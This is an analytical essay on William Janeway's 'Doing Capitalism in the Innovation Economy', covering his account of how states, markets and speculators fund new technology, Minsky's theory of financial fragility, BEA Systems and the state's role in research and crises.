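# William Janeway's "Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy" and its three-player game

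## The book and its three players

*Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* is a book by the American economist and venture capital investor William H. Janeway about how capitalist economies pay for new technology. Janeway argues that growth over the past 250 years has come from a continuing interaction between the state, the market economy and financial capitalism, which he calls the three-player game. Nobody can calculate in advance what a fundamentally new technology will earn, so the money for it has to come from funders who do not insist on that calculation, namely governments with a mission such as national defence and speculators during a boom.

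Janeway trained as an economist and worked as an investor. He took a doctorate in economics at Cambridge in 1971 under Richard Kahn, a leading student of John Maynard Keynes, with a thesis on the British Labour government of 1929–31. His curriculum vitae then lists seventeen years at the investment bank F. Eberstadt and, from 1988, a post at the private equity firm Warburg Pincus, where he ran technology investing until 2000 and served as vice chairman from 2001 to 2006. His best-known investment there was the software company BEA Systems. He also co-founded the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which supports research outside the economic mainstream. Hyman Minsky, an American economist who studied financial instability, called him a "theorist-practitioner". Janeway dedicated the book to the memory of Minsky and Ferdinand Eberstadt.

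Cambridge University Press published the book's first edition in November 2012, subtitled *Markets, Speculation and the State*, and a revised edition in May 2018, subtitled *Reconfiguring the Three-Player Game between Markets, Speculators and the State*. Each edition has two halves. The first is a practitioner's memoir, which the journalist David Warsh describes in *The Practitioner's Tale*, published in strategy+business, as a tour of Wall Street's transformation after its deregulation in May 1975. The second is a theorist's account, with one part on financial bubbles and another on the state. The 2018 edition reprints the 2012 introduction, where Janeway defines his terms, and adds a conclusion on "the dark side" of the game. Janeway (2018) worries there that a digital revolution that the state sponsored and speculators funded now threatens the authority of governments, and that the populist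 reaction in the West gives China an opening to take the lead in innovation.

### The players

Janeway defines the state as the political body with enough coercive authority to set the rules for the other players. Its rulers may want conquest, defence, economic development or social insurance. They can grant monopolies and privileges, and can also exploit the other two players. But they need economic and financial resources for everything they do, and business and financial interests constantly try to capture the state's authority or bend it to their advantage. Janeway adds that treating the state as a single actor is rarely useful.

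The market economy is the set of institutions through which people produce and exchange goods and services. Its virtues are regularity and predictability. Textbooks describe many small competitors, none of which can dictate a price, but historical markets have had guild rules, tariffs and state-approved monopolies. Janeway takes from Adam Smith the observation that everyone exposed to competition tries to escape it. Some firms succeed by innovating until they dominate a market and can earn a rent, the economists' term for profit beyond what competition would allow. Many more fail, and they try to rig the market or ask the state to intervene.

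Financial capitalism grows out of the market economy's need for credit, because somebody has to finance goods from the day a producer starts work until the day a customer pays. The people who provide that credit can build up money they can move quickly. They become capitalists in Janeway's sense when they use it to profit from breaks in the normal course of markets and politics, such as a new trade route, product or transport network. Financiers earn their return by disrupting settled markets with powerful new competition. But they also depend on markets and governments, which Janeway notes they have at times needed to survive. He quotes the French historian Fernand Braudel, who wrote that capitalism does not invent the market, production or consumption but "merely uses them".

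Janeway uses the word "game" loosely. In mathematical game theory, an analyst lists each player's options, assigns a payoff to every combination and looks for an equilibrium, an outcome that no player can improve on by changing only its own choice. Janeway offers no payoff tables or equilibria. In a 2022 interview on the investment podcast Rational Reminder (*Episode 194*), he compared the game to the three-body problem in physics, in which three masses pull on one another and no general formula gives their paths. His players also lack the single set of preferences that game theory usually gives each player. For example, one branch of a state may be fighting a monopoly that another branch created. Janeway's game is a way of reading history. An observer can use it to decide where to look for the money and the damage, but it does not predict when a boom will end, and it is hard to name an event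 that would prove it wrong.

### From research to productivity

When the game goes well, spending by one player draws in the next. The state pays for fundamental research, which Janeway calls the upstream stage. This research proceeds by trial and error "and error and error", and most of it leads nowhere. Governments have not always paid for it. Rich philanthropists supported early science, and later large corporations put part of their monopoly profits into laboratories, including the one at the telephone company AT&T that invented the transistor.

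Some of the research yields a technology that excites investors, and speculators then fund a network based on it, such as canals, railways, an electricity grid or the internet. Nobody can know what such a network is worth until people are using it, but speculators don't need to know, because they can profit by selling their shares at a higher price even if the project later fails.

Next, firms and users discover what the network is good for. In the Rational Reminder interview, Janeway calls the mail-order businesses of Montgomery Ward and Sears Roebuck the killer apps of the railroad age, and gives word processing and spreadsheets as the equivalents for the personal computer. The search can take decades. The laser had no commercial uses for twenty years or more, and few people would have guessed that the big ones would be supermarket checkouts and recorded music. Electrification was slower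 still. According to an article from The Breakthrough Institute, it took twenty years to reach street lighting and another twenty to reach mass transit, then transformed manufacturing in the 1920s and reached consumer products such as washing machines in the 1950s. Productivity and living standards rise only as these uses spread.

Building, selling and finding uses all count as downstream, though Janeway sometimes treats building networks as a separate phase. The process is also not strictly sequential. In a March 2013 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he described loops between a core technology and its applications, in which users ask for particular improvements and each general improvement makes new uses possible.

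### Who pays for a network

Janeway uses two cases to mark the extremes of how networks are funded, and in neither did the expected economic return decide what got built. Promoters and speculators built the original British railway system. Parliament approved the companies, but private investors supplied the capital, in one share boom in the 1830s and a much larger one in the 1840s. The country got its railways, along with competing lines over the same routes and a destructive price war. In the United States, government planned, built and paid for the interstate highways. That system has its own excesses, with long stretches of superhighway across the emptiest parts of the American West.

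The price wars broke out because nearly all of a network's spending comes at the start, while carrying one more ton of freight or supplying one more unit of electricity costs almost nothing. When rival lines cut their prices towards that small extra cost, their revenue no longer covers the debt that paid for the track. Janeway told the Carnegie Council audience that Americans built five trunk railroads between New York and Chicago, enough to guarantee that none of them would make money. The banker J.P. Morgan, who had sold the railroads' bonds to investors, spent the last thirty years of his life trying to stop the owners from undercutting one another. He failed, and the price wars ended only when a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, intervened.

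Many American networks had both public and private funding from the beginning. New York State guaranteed the bonds for the Erie Canal, and in the 1860s and 1870s the federal government gave transcontinental railroad promoters land equal to 9 percent of what became the lower 48 states.

Neither of Janeway's two extremes, Britain's early railways and the American interstates, follows his whole sequence from public research through speculation to a new economy. The railways came more from mechanical tinkering than from state-funded science, and the interstates needed no speculators. Both, however, had funding that did not depend on a forecast of profit. His argument requires such funding, and a bubble is one way to provide it. The American digital industries after the Second World War fit the full sequence much better, and Janeway regards that period as the game "at its most productive".

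### Two ways it goes wrong

The 2012 introduction also describes two bad versions of the game, with the same players. In one, a boom collapses and the losses spread, usually through credit, to people who had no part in it. Banks that have lent to speculators also lend ordinary businesses the money they need to operate from week to week, so when the banks get into trouble, those businesses cut jobs or close. Their owners and workers then turn to politicians for relief.

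In the other version, people who have succeeded in the market economy use politics to protect their hold on it. Janeway calls them "malefactors of great wealth", borrowing Theodore Roosevelt's phrase. He returned to this danger in *False Economies*, a January 2025 essay for the commentary site Project Syndicate. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, he described how an innovator earns rents by displacing an established firm, becomes the established firm, and can then spend those rents on keeping the next innovator out. His example was Elon Musk, and he blamed Supreme Court rulings of 1976 and 2010 that extended free-speech protection to political contributions. Musk made his fortune in companies more than in finance, which suggests that capture is a risk from any large winner, not only from financiers.

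### Why efficiency is the wrong test

Economists commonly judge an economy by its efficiency, meaning whether all resources go to the uses people value most. The purest statement of this idea is a 1954 model by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, in which people trade once and for all every good that will ever exist, under every condition that might arise. Janeway objects in *Tolerating waste* (2012), the last numbered chapter of the first edition, that innovation is "banned by hypothesis" in such a world, because people cannot trade in advance goods that no one has yet imagined. He writes that he left academic economics because he could not accept this as a plausible account of reality.

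His alternative starts by distinguishing two kinds of waste. Schumpeterian waste, named after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist of "creative destruction", is the failed research, useless inventions and bankrupt ventures that inevitably come with innovation. An investor who never loses money is betting only on sure things, and so is not innovating. Janeway said at the Carnegie Council that it takes a hundred Pets.com to find one Amazon. Pets.com was an online pet shop that failed in the dot-com crash.

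Newer mainstream theory allows for some of this. In the growth models of Aghion and Howitt, most competitors in an innovation race lose, and the winner's temporary monopoly makes the race worth entering. Janeway grants this in *False Economies*, but he still objects that the original model assumes innovators know enough about the future to choose the best level of research spending, when he thinks they cannot.

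Keynesian waste is labour and equipment left idle for lack of demand. Janeway treats it as worse than a pause because workers lose skills and machines rust. Keynes used a deliberately absurd example to argue that even burying banknotes in disused coal mines, and leaving private firms to dig them up, would be better than the Treasury doing nothing. He did not win the argument in the 1930s. Full employment came back with mobilisation for war, which Janeway considers the most wasteful state investment imaginable.

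An efficiency test leads officials to misjudge both kinds of waste. If they must justify each project by its return, they will cut research because most of it fails, and tolerate unemployment because few projects that might employ people can be shown in advance to be worthwhile. These mistakes reinforce each other. Janeway argues that when jobs are plentiful, investors back a greater number of risky projects and workers displaced by new technology find other jobs sooner, so innovation increases and does less damage.

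This argument is persuasive against people who would cut every programme that isn't demonstrably profitable, but it is much less helpful for deciding how much waste is too much. Janeway concedes that inefficiency is no virtue in itself, but if the future is as uncertain as he believes, no one can reliably tell necessary failures from bad spending until the results are known. His example of tolerating waste successfully is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that put $11 billion into developing Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and backed six candidates at once. Regulators authorised the first vaccines before the end of that year. But a vaccine programme has a clear goal and produces results quickly, while the backers of a new railway or a new branch of physics may wait decades to learn whether it succeeded.

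## How speculation pays for new technology

### BEA Systems

The stock market boom of the late 1990s made BEA Systems, Janeway's best-known investment, one of the most profitable investments in the history of venture capital. Bill Coleman, Ed Scott and Alfred Chuang, who had all worked at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, founded BEA in 1995 to sell middleware, software that carries messages between different kinds of computer and keeps transactions in order. Banks and airlines were moving work from IBM mainframes to networks of cheaper servers at the time, and they needed a reliable link between the two.

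They worked out that they needed $50 million, mostly to build a sales force. In an interview for siliconindia's *$50 Million Up Front* (2001), Chuang recalled that Silicon Valley venture firms usually put $2 million to $5 million into a first round, and that nobody wanted to pay for salespeople. But Warburg Pincus paid for the early planning in return for the right of first refusal on investing the full $50 million, and then bought half the company.

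BEA acquired most of its technology, because writing its own would have taken years and large companies did not trust new code. Its first main product, Tuxedo, came from AT&T's Bell Labs, and the software company Novell owned it. By Chuang's account, Tuxedo brought in no more than $3 million a year, but Novell asked for a guarantee of about $50 million over three years, and Warburg Pincus backed the guarantee. eWeek's *BEA Timeline* lists several other purchases, ending in 1998 with WebLogic, which made software for running business applications on the internet. BEA gave WebLogic's product free to programmers and charged their employers once they put it into service. Chuang credited this with turning BEA into a billion-dollar company.

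Warburg Pincus invested $54 million in BEA and took out about $6.4 billion, roughly 120 times its money, according to Warsh's review in strategy+business. The stake had been worth about $500 million in late 1997, a few months after BEA went public. BEA's sales grew perhaps sevenfold between then and 2001, which explains a good part of the later gain. The rest came from investors paying more for each dollar of sales.

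BEA's shares peaked at $85 in December 2000. Oracle bought the company in 2008 for $19.375 a share, as Fortune's *Why Oracle sweetened its bid for BEA* (2008) reported, so anyone who bought at the peak and held on lost 77 percent. If Warburg Pincus had made its actual proceeds by selling every share at the peak price, the same shares would have brought about $1.5 billion from Oracle. It sold in stages at lower prices, so it had more shares and would have received more. Even $1.5 billion would have been a superb return on $54 million, though it would have taken thirteen years. *Apotheosis* (2012), Janeway's chapter on BEA, attributes the returns "in good measure to the speculative excess of equity investors".

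Janeway's doctoral research may have helped him to sell in time. He had studied the crash of 1929, before which shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose tenfold in less than two years, and he recognised the pattern when BEA's shares did much the same. Many other venture investors also got out in time. Venture funds handed their own investors more than $20 billion in cash and shares in the first three months of 2000, just before the market peaked, according to a count cited in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a research review by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021). That was more than five times the total two quarters earlier.

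### Cash and Control

BEA also illustrates the rule that Janeway calls Cash and Control. He had learned it thirteen years earlier from Bethesda Research Laboratories, a company that made enzymes and other supplies for genetic engineers and almost went bankrupt. In 1981 Janeway's firm, Eberstadt, sold about $20 million of Bethesda's common stock to institutional clients. The money was supposed to last about two years, but within about three months the company had spent it on staff, equipment and buildings. Janeway tells the story in *Living with Uncertainty/Investing in Ignorance* (2015), a talk at Downing College, Cambridge.

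The business was worth saving because it had more than $10 million in annual revenue and was growing fast. Eberstadt's clients could afford to put in more, but Eberstadt had no seat on the board, the clients' shares carried no special protection, and the founders still had control. Janeway recruited Fred Adler, a venture capitalist skilled at taking businesses apart, by promising him 10 percent of the equity, which Janeway had no power to give at the time. The company's entire stock was growing inside eggs in a rented warehouse. The founders held out until late one night, when the warehouse's owner threatened to cut the power over unpaid rent. They then signed, and the clients put in another $5.5 million. A year later the company became part of Life Technologies, a profitable business with $100 million in revenue.

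Janeway concluded that an investor should secure both cash and control before anything goes wrong. Cash gives the investor time to find out what the problem is, and control lets the investor use that time, for example by dismissing the chief executive or forcing a sale. Eberstadt's clients had plenty of cash in January 1982 but could do nothing useful with it until they also had control. At BEA, by contrast, Warburg Pincus owned half the company from the start and had committed enough money that the founders would not have to look for more in a bad market. Coleman and Scott understood that danger because an earlier start-up of theirs had fallen apart after a year, when it could no longer get venture funding.

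The safest cash comes from customers, since a company that lives on its sales does not depend on investors' willingness to fund it. Janeway also applies the rule of holding cash to larger players, such as the bank J.P. Morgan before the 2008 crisis and China with its $3 trillion of foreign currency reserves. But holding cash can't protect everyone at once, because in a panic each bank or company that hoards it makes it scarcer for the others.

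### Why nobody can do the sum

Janeway takes his idea of uncertainty from an article Keynes published in 1937. A casino running a roulette wheel faces risk, not uncertainty. It can calculate what the wheel will earn over a year because it knows every possible result and how often each will come up. Keynes used "uncertainty" for matters about which "we simply do not know", such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and how soon a new invention would become obsolete.

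Analysts normally value an investment by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability, adding up the results and comparing the total with the cost. Suppose a railway costs 100 to build and will be worth 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It is worth building if the chance of success is above 10 percent. But if nobody has built a railway before, analysts have no record to show whether the chance is 5 percent or 20 percent. The 1,000 is also a guess, because it depends on businesses that nobody has thought of yet. Analysts can still do the calculation, but the result is no more reliable than these guesses.

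Those businesses can take decades to appear. In Janeway's example, work began on the first American railroad in 1828, and Montgomery Ward began selling by mail order in 1872. At an interest rate of 8 percent, a dollar of profit 44 years away is worth about three cents today. Even a promoter who foresaw mail order in 1828 could hardly have used it to justify laying track, though railroads earned money from freight and passengers much sooner. The wait was shorter for the internet, which grew from a military research network that linked its first computers in 1969, 25 years before Amazon was founded. People also guess wrong about what a technology is for. Janeway and colleagues note that one early use of the telephone was to broadcast entertainment into homes.

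Share prices offer a way round the problem. Janeway (2012) calls the mechanism "Keynes' Bridge" in his lecture slides, *Reasoning about Rationality*. Keynes observed that nobody will build a new business if a similar one is for sale on the stock exchange for less, but that people will spend extravagantly on a project they can float at an immediate profit. If a railway line costs 100 to build and the stock market values similar lines at 150, a promoter can build one, sell the shares and keep 50 without any opinion about what the line will eventually earn. The economist James Tobin later expressed the comparison as a ratio called q, an asset's market value divided by its replacement cost. In this example q is 1.5, and any value above 1 is a reason to build.

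Investors don't need an opinion about the railway either, provided they expect to sell their shares to somebody else. Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper beauty contest whose prize goes to whoever picks the most popular faces. Each entrant ignores their own taste and tries to guess what the others will choose. As long as most investors expect prices to rise, they keep supplying the money that promoters use to build.

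Some economists think a boom and crash can happen even when investors are fully rational. Janeway and colleagues describe a model of this by Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi. Share prices rise at first on good news about a new technology. Then the whole economy adopts it, investors can no longer avoid its risks by spreading their money around, and prices fall. The result looks like a bubble in hindsight. However, investors in the model can put probabilities on how productive the technology will be, and Keynes argued that they can't do this for something really new.

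### Equity, debt and the damage afterwards

The harm a crash does depends largely on who owes money to whom. Minsky sorted borrowers into three kinds by whether their income covers their payments. If a borrower repays a debt of 100 in ten equal yearly parts, with interest at 8 percent, the first year's payment is 18, with 10 in principal and 8 in interest.

A borrower with an income of 20 can pay all of it, and Minsky called this hedge finance. With an income of 10, the borrower can pay the interest and 2 of the principal but has to borrow 8 to pay the rest. This is speculative finance, and it works as long as lenders will renew the loan. A borrower with an income of 5 can't even pay the interest. It has to borrow 13, so it ends the year owing 103, more than it started with. Minsky called this Ponzi finance, although it need not involve fraud. Such a borrower survives only if it can keep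 borrowing or sell what it owns for more than it owes.

A borrower can slip from one kind to the next without doing anything. If the interest rate rises to 12 percent, a payment of 22 falls due, and the first borrower can no longer pay in full and the second can't cover its interest. Minsky thought quiet years made an economy more fragile in this way. When few loans go bad, lenders accept smaller safety margins, and more borrowers rely on refinancing. Then a modest shock can force many of them to sell assets at the same time.

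Shares don't create this problem, because a company owes its shareholders no fixed payments. When the price collapses, they are poorer, but they can't demand their money back. This is why Janeway tests a bubble by its locus as well as its focus. Focus is what the money is spent on. Locus is whether the money comes mainly from equity sold on the stock market or from debt that runs through the banks. In a 2021 essay for the magazine Noema, Janeway calls a bubble productive when speculators put their money into a technology with uses across the whole economy.

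Janeway usually compares the dot-com boom with the credit boom of 2004 to 2007. The dot-com boom put stock market money into the commercial internet and left behind fibre-optic cable, software and companies such as Amazon. The credit boom put bank credit into housing, or as he said at Downing College, into "beach houses in the Nevada desert". It left houses, which people can live in but which don't make other industries more productive. Unemployment in the United States peaked at a little over 6 percent after the dot-com crash and at 10 percent after the housing crash.

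A boom can fund a transformative technology and still cause wide economic damage. Bonds paid for much of the track on American railroads, and in 1873 the failure of Jay Cooke's bank, which had been financing one of them, set off a panic and a long depression. The dot-com boom also relied more on debt than Janeway's comparison suggests. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay their cable, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history up to then. But much of that debt was in bonds, and the losses did not stop banks from lending to other borrowers.

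### Do booms fund better technology?

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) examined whether booms just fund more bad companies. They followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had become of them by the end of 2010. They compared companies first funded in busy quarters, when venture firms were backing an unusually large number of start-ups, with those first funded in quiet ones.

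| | First funded in a busy quarter | First funded in a quiet quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Citations per patent, companies that went public | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups funded in busy quarters failed more often, but their successes were bigger. Lower standards among investors could explain the extra failures but not the bigger successes. Multiplying the share of companies that went public by their average value gives about $38 million for each start-up funded in a busy quarter, against $26 million in a quiet one, although the busy-quarter companies also raised more money. The gap in value remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared only companies that went public in the same year, so selling shares when prices were high doesn't fully explain it.

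A harder problem is that good ideas attract money. Inventors may simply have had riskier and more exciting ideas to offer in busy quarters. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore looked at how much money leveraged buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, largely with borrowed money, and have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments often set a single budget for buyouts and venture capital, so when that budget grows, some of the extra money reaches start-ups regardless of the state of technology. The effects were larger when measured this way, which suggests that the money itself leads investors to take more risk. The method would fail if the conditions that help buyout funds raise money, such as cheap credit, also change investors' appetite for risk up to two years later.

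Two details limit the result. Leaving out companies funded from 1998 to 2000 cut the estimated effect on failure by more than half but did not eliminate it. Only experienced investors had bigger successes in hot markets, while inexperienced investors had more failures without clear evidence of offsetting gains.

In their 2021 review with Janeway, the same researchers report evidence on both sides. Venture-backed companies produce an even larger share of the most influential patents during booms than at other times. But doubling the commitments to venture funds also raises start-ups' valuations by 7 to 20 percent. Since 2014, very large investments in older start-ups have coincided with fewer new ones receiving money, possibly because a few big funds back a few favourites and early investors follow them. After the dot-com crash, venture firms heavily invested in information technology were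 more likely to stop funding their biotechnology companies, even though those companies had nothing to do with the crash.

Employees bear some of the harm as well. In *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, Bai (2025) found that jobs start-ups create in hot markets end sooner, and that scientists and engineers who take them are promoted more slowly over the next two to five years.

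All of this concerns venture capital, which is highly concentrated. In a 2020 article that the review cites, Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda found that the 50 largest fundraisers collected more than half of all venture money between 2014 and 2018, and that the money went to a few industries and places. For forty years most of it has gone to information technology and biotechnology. A boom in clean energy lasted only from 2004 to 2006. So there is fairly good evidence that hot markets pay for more daring software and biotechnology companies, but much weaker evidence that they would pay for a new energy system. We also can't learn much from start-ups about funding railways or power grids, which cost far more to build.

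### The bubbles people remember

For networks, the evidence is mostly historical. William Quinn and John Turner, financial historians at Queen's University Belfast, compare three centuries of bubbles in *Boom and Bust* (2020). They find that bubbles need assets that are easy to trade, plentiful money and credit, and many people who buy only to resell. Either a new technology or government policy can set one off. Quinn and Turner accept that some technology bubbles pay for innovations that cautious investors would not fund. They also cover land booms in Australia in the 1880s and Japan in the 1980s, which led to heavy losses and produced no new technology.

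Janeway agrees that most bubbles are useless, and calls them banal. London alone had about ten waves of speculation between 1815 and 1914, and in one, investors lent Honduras money for a railway to carry ships overland between the oceans. He argues only that speculators occasionally happen to fund something important that would otherwise have been built much later or not at all.

Famous cases are a poor test of Janeway's claim that speculation pays for new technology. People remember the railway and internet booms as productive because those technologies succeeded, but they forget booms in technologies that failed and overlook important technologies that spread without a bubble. A better test would be to list technologies first and then check which had bubbles. Janeway and colleagues describe a study by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch that does this for 58 technologies over 150 years. Some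 had bubbles and some did not, so speculation is not a necessary stage for every new technology. Janeway's claim could still hold for expensive networks, but there have been few of those, and we cannot observe how railways would have developed in the 1840s without speculators.

Sometimes a bubble forms around the right technology and sets it back. In the early 1880s London investors rushed into the Brush electric light company, paying £7 for shares issued at £3. Within a year its patents looked doubtful and its lighting system out of date. Electricity went on to transform industry, but the United States and Germany led the way while British investors remained wary. Janeway's 2012 slides quote the historian David Kynaston, who describes the same thing happening to the first British carmakers after a swindler had raised money for them. Carmakers feared being cheated again, and investors assumed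 any car company asking for money was a bad one.

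## What the state does, and how reviewers judged the book

In Janeway's three-player game, the state has two jobs. It funds research and early demand before a boom, and it keeps the rest of the economy running after the crash. The American government, for example, spent decades paying for the research behind the internet and buying the first unreliable products before speculators started buying internet shares.

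### From company laboratories to the Pentagon

Large companies did much of the early research. General Electric, AT&T, IBM and Xerox "funded Nobel Prize winners", Janeway told the Carnegie Council. They used monopoly profits that, in standard theory, they would have paid out to shareholders or given up by cutting prices. The state helped spread the results. It let AT&T keep its telephone monopoly but confined the company to communications, so the young computer industry could use Bell Labs' other inventions.

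Washington has funded science on a large scale since 1940, so public and corporate research overlapped for decades before the company laboratories shrank. Janeway gives two reasons for the laboratories' decline. Competition and deregulation eroded monopoly profits, and from 1982 American rules let companies buy back their own shares, which raised the share price more reliably than research did. In *No Science, No Startups*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank blames the decline almost entirely on buybacks. But AT&T lost its monopoly in 1984, two years after the rule change, so the two causes are hard to separate.

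The Defense Department paid for research and also bought products that were "much too unreliable, much too expensive" for commercial customers, as Janeway put it in a podcast interview quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Bill Janeway has an interesting story on technological revolutions* (2018). These orders mattered because production costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make at first, commercial buyers will pay $20, and each doubling of total output cuts the cost by a fifth. The maker then has to produce about 150 times its initial output before it can sell to those buyers at cost. An air force that needs the chip for a missile will pay the higher price in the meantime.

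The department attached conditions to its money. A company that took it had to license any resulting patents to others on fair terms, and an important supplier had to help a second company make the same product. The Pentagon wanted a backup in case a supplier failed, but the rule also spread knowledge. Texas Instruments, which began by making instruments for the oil industry, taught IBM how to manufacture silicon reliably.

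Janeway thinks this history explains why most venture capital has gone into information technology and biomedicine, where the federal government had already spent tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The pattern gives his view some support, though officials and investors may both have been following the same promising science. General Electric and DuPont, however, spent thirty years and tens of billions of dollars of their own money on plastics, which suggests that a patient company can sometimes fill the state's role.

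Janeway does not support every kind of public spending on technology. In 2013 he criticised the Obama administration for guaranteeing loans to start-ups it hoped would win, instead of making old and new companies compete for orders as the Pentagon had done. His examples were Solyndra, A123 and Tesla. The first two went bankrupt, but Tesla repaid its government loan two months after he spoke and later became the world's most valuable carmaker. By Janeway's own argument about Schumpeterian waste, one success on that scale could make up for two failures, although the government, as a lender, earned only interest.

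### Why market failure was not enough

Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 had already made an economic case for public research funding. Suppose a research project costs 10 and adds 50 to the economy, but earns only 8 for the company that pays for it, because competitors learn from the results and the patents expire. The company won't do the research, even though the country would be 40 better off. Economists call this a market failure, and their usual remedy is government funding.

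Janeway accepts the market-failure argument for government spending but denies that it ever persuaded governments to spend much. He covers the argument in a chapter called "The Failure of Market Failure", and he writes in the book's introduction that large spending took "causes that transcend economic calculation", namely national development, national security and the conquest of disease. The United States went to the moon to beat the Russians, and nobody has ever done an audited cost-benefit analysis of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

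The dates support Janeway, since Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 and the Pentagon set up its research agency ARPA in 1958, both before Nelson and Arrow published. The National Academies also describe American politicians citing national security to win wider support for aeronautical research after the First World War and for the interstate highways in 1956.

The economists' market-failure argument may still have helped to protect research budgets once they existed. The think tank ITIF, summarising a talk by Janeway, credited the argument with making tax breaks for research and public funding of basic science "uncontroversial" for many years. In 1999 the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* reviewed several serious theoretical objections to subsidising research but upheld the general case for it. The market-failure argument seems better than missions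 at defending existing budgets, though less effective at creating large new ones.

A mission also protects officials from having to justify each grant. Janeway complained in 2013 that Congress had made the science agencies measure the economic return on past research. He expects the same pressure whenever a government calls its spending industrial policy. Such policy worked for Japan and South Korea, which were copying industries that other countries had already proved profitable. It failed in France, Britain and Germany, which each backed a national computer company from the 1960s.

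The French case is awkward for Janeway because France did have a security mission. It launched its computer programme after Washington blocked the export of powerful American computers to its nuclear weapons laboratories. But the French government backed a single company, while the Pentagon kept several in competition, so the way a government spends the money may matter as much as its reason for spending it.

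Auerbach (2026), in *An essay on the productive state*, objects to the phrase "market failure" for a different reason, which is that it treats government action as an exception in an economy that otherwise runs itself, when states have played a foundational part throughout history. Janeway's objection is mainly political, and a reader could accept it and still think that Nelson and Arrow had the economics right.

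### After the crash

For the state's second job, Janeway relies on Minsky's *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (1986). In *Keynes, Minsky, and Me* (2026), a working paper based on a talk he gave that May, Janeway picks out three effects of a large government deficit in a crisis. The deficit supports incomes and jobs, gives companies cash to pay their debts, and supplies safe bonds to investors who no longer want risky assets. Most economists of Minsky's time considered only the effect on incomes and jobs.

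The effect on companies' cash follows from accounting. In an economy with no foreign trade, where workers spend all their wages and owners save all their profits, total profits equal investment plus the government's deficit. Suppose companies owe 12 a year on their debts. In a boom they invest 20, the budget balances, and profits are 20. After a crash, investment falls to 8, profits fall to 8, and many companies default. But if tax receipts fall and unemployment benefits rise until the deficit reaches 7, profits are 15 and companies as a group can still pay what they owe.

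A small government can't do this. Janeway estimates that federal spending was only about 2 percent of American national income in 1929. As a student in 1964, he helped the Princeton economist Lester Chandler estimate that restoring full employment in 1933 would have required a deficit about three times total federal spending in 1932. After World War II, pensions, public health insurance and the Cold War military made the government large enough to do it.

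In a panic, the central bank also lends against assets that nobody will buy, so banks don't have to dump them and drag prices down further. Minsky thought the combination worked, but that its success led to trouble later, because lenders who survive one crisis expect a rescue in the next and take bigger risks.

Janeway describes how far this had gone by 2006, two years before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Banks were letting companies owned by buyout funds pay their interest with more debt whenever they liked, which is Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense. Investors were so calm that three years of insurance against a fall in American share prices cost only 2 percent a year. These examples fit Minsky's theory but don't show that earlier rescues were to blame, because Minsky thought quiet years alone would make lenders careless.

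Sanjay Unni (2014), reviewing the book in the journal Quantitative Finance, took Janeway to be suspicious of rescues for this reason. That reading seems too strong. In his introduction, Janeway treats preserving the market economy after a bubble as one of the state's central tasks, and in his 2026 paper he approves of Minsky's deficits. He wants the restraint to come earlier. He would let a bubble in shares run, but come down on the banks "like a ton of bricks" once they start lending customers the interest on their loans. The rule is clear, but regulators would have to enforce it at the height of a boom, when banks and borrowers are making money and have the most influence over politicians.

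Minsky's remedy also needs a government that will keep running deficits until private spending recovers. After 2008, governments rescued the banks, but several then cut public spending while unemployment was still high. Janeway compares Britain's cuts with the Treasury's defeat of Keynes in 1929–31, which he wrote his doctoral thesis on. Minsky, who died in 1996, had wanted governments to do much more than run deficits, with large public works and government jobs for the unemployed, and was frustrated that so much of the stabilising came from military spending. Janeway now considers that programme "sadly off the table" in the United States.

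### The dark side of the game

In 2012 Janeway described the American state as "frozen as an economic actor". He is more pessimistic in the 2018 edition, arguing that the technology the state paid for is helping to weaken the state. He develops this argument in the chapter *The digital revolution* and in the conclusion, *The Dark Side of the Three-Player Game*.

Uber and Airbnb entered markets full of rules about insurance, licences and fire safety, and treated many of those rules as obstacles. Janeway thought they would eventually have to make peace with governments, as AT&T had done in 1913, when it settled with Washington and secured its place as the national telephone company. Google and Amazon posed a harder problem, because a company in their position that gets ahead for any reason can keep increasing its lead. Its services attract users, whose data improves the algorithms, and the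 better service attracts more users.

Janeway then connects these companies to inequality. According to research he cites from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the most productive 5 percent of firms kept raising their productivity at the historic rate after the dot-com crash while the rest stagnated. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that workers' share of income fell most in industries where a few firms had gained the most market share. Digital technology also made it easier to automate jobs or move them abroad. Governments failed to cushion the people who lost out, many of whom turned against government, and social media amplified their anger. In a February 2018 talk, *The Digital Revolution and the State*, Janeway said that these media were undermining the political processes that give the state its legitimacy.

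Each of these steps is plausible, but the evidence for the whole chain is thin. China's rise owed much to Chinese policy. The 2008 crisis and the austerity that followed also gave voters other reasons to distrust governments. Janeway calls digital technology a contributor to the populist reaction, which is easier to defend than calling it the main cause.

In this chapter, Janeway also disputes the view of Robert Gordon, an economic historian who argued that computers had delivered most of their productivity gains by about 2005. Janeway replies that Gordon gave steam and electricity a century or more to affect the economy but computers only 45 years. After 45 years of American railroads, the mail-order business had barely started. This is a fair criticism of Gordon's method, although it assumes that every technological revolution takes about as long as the previous ones.

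### Efficiency and the state since 2024

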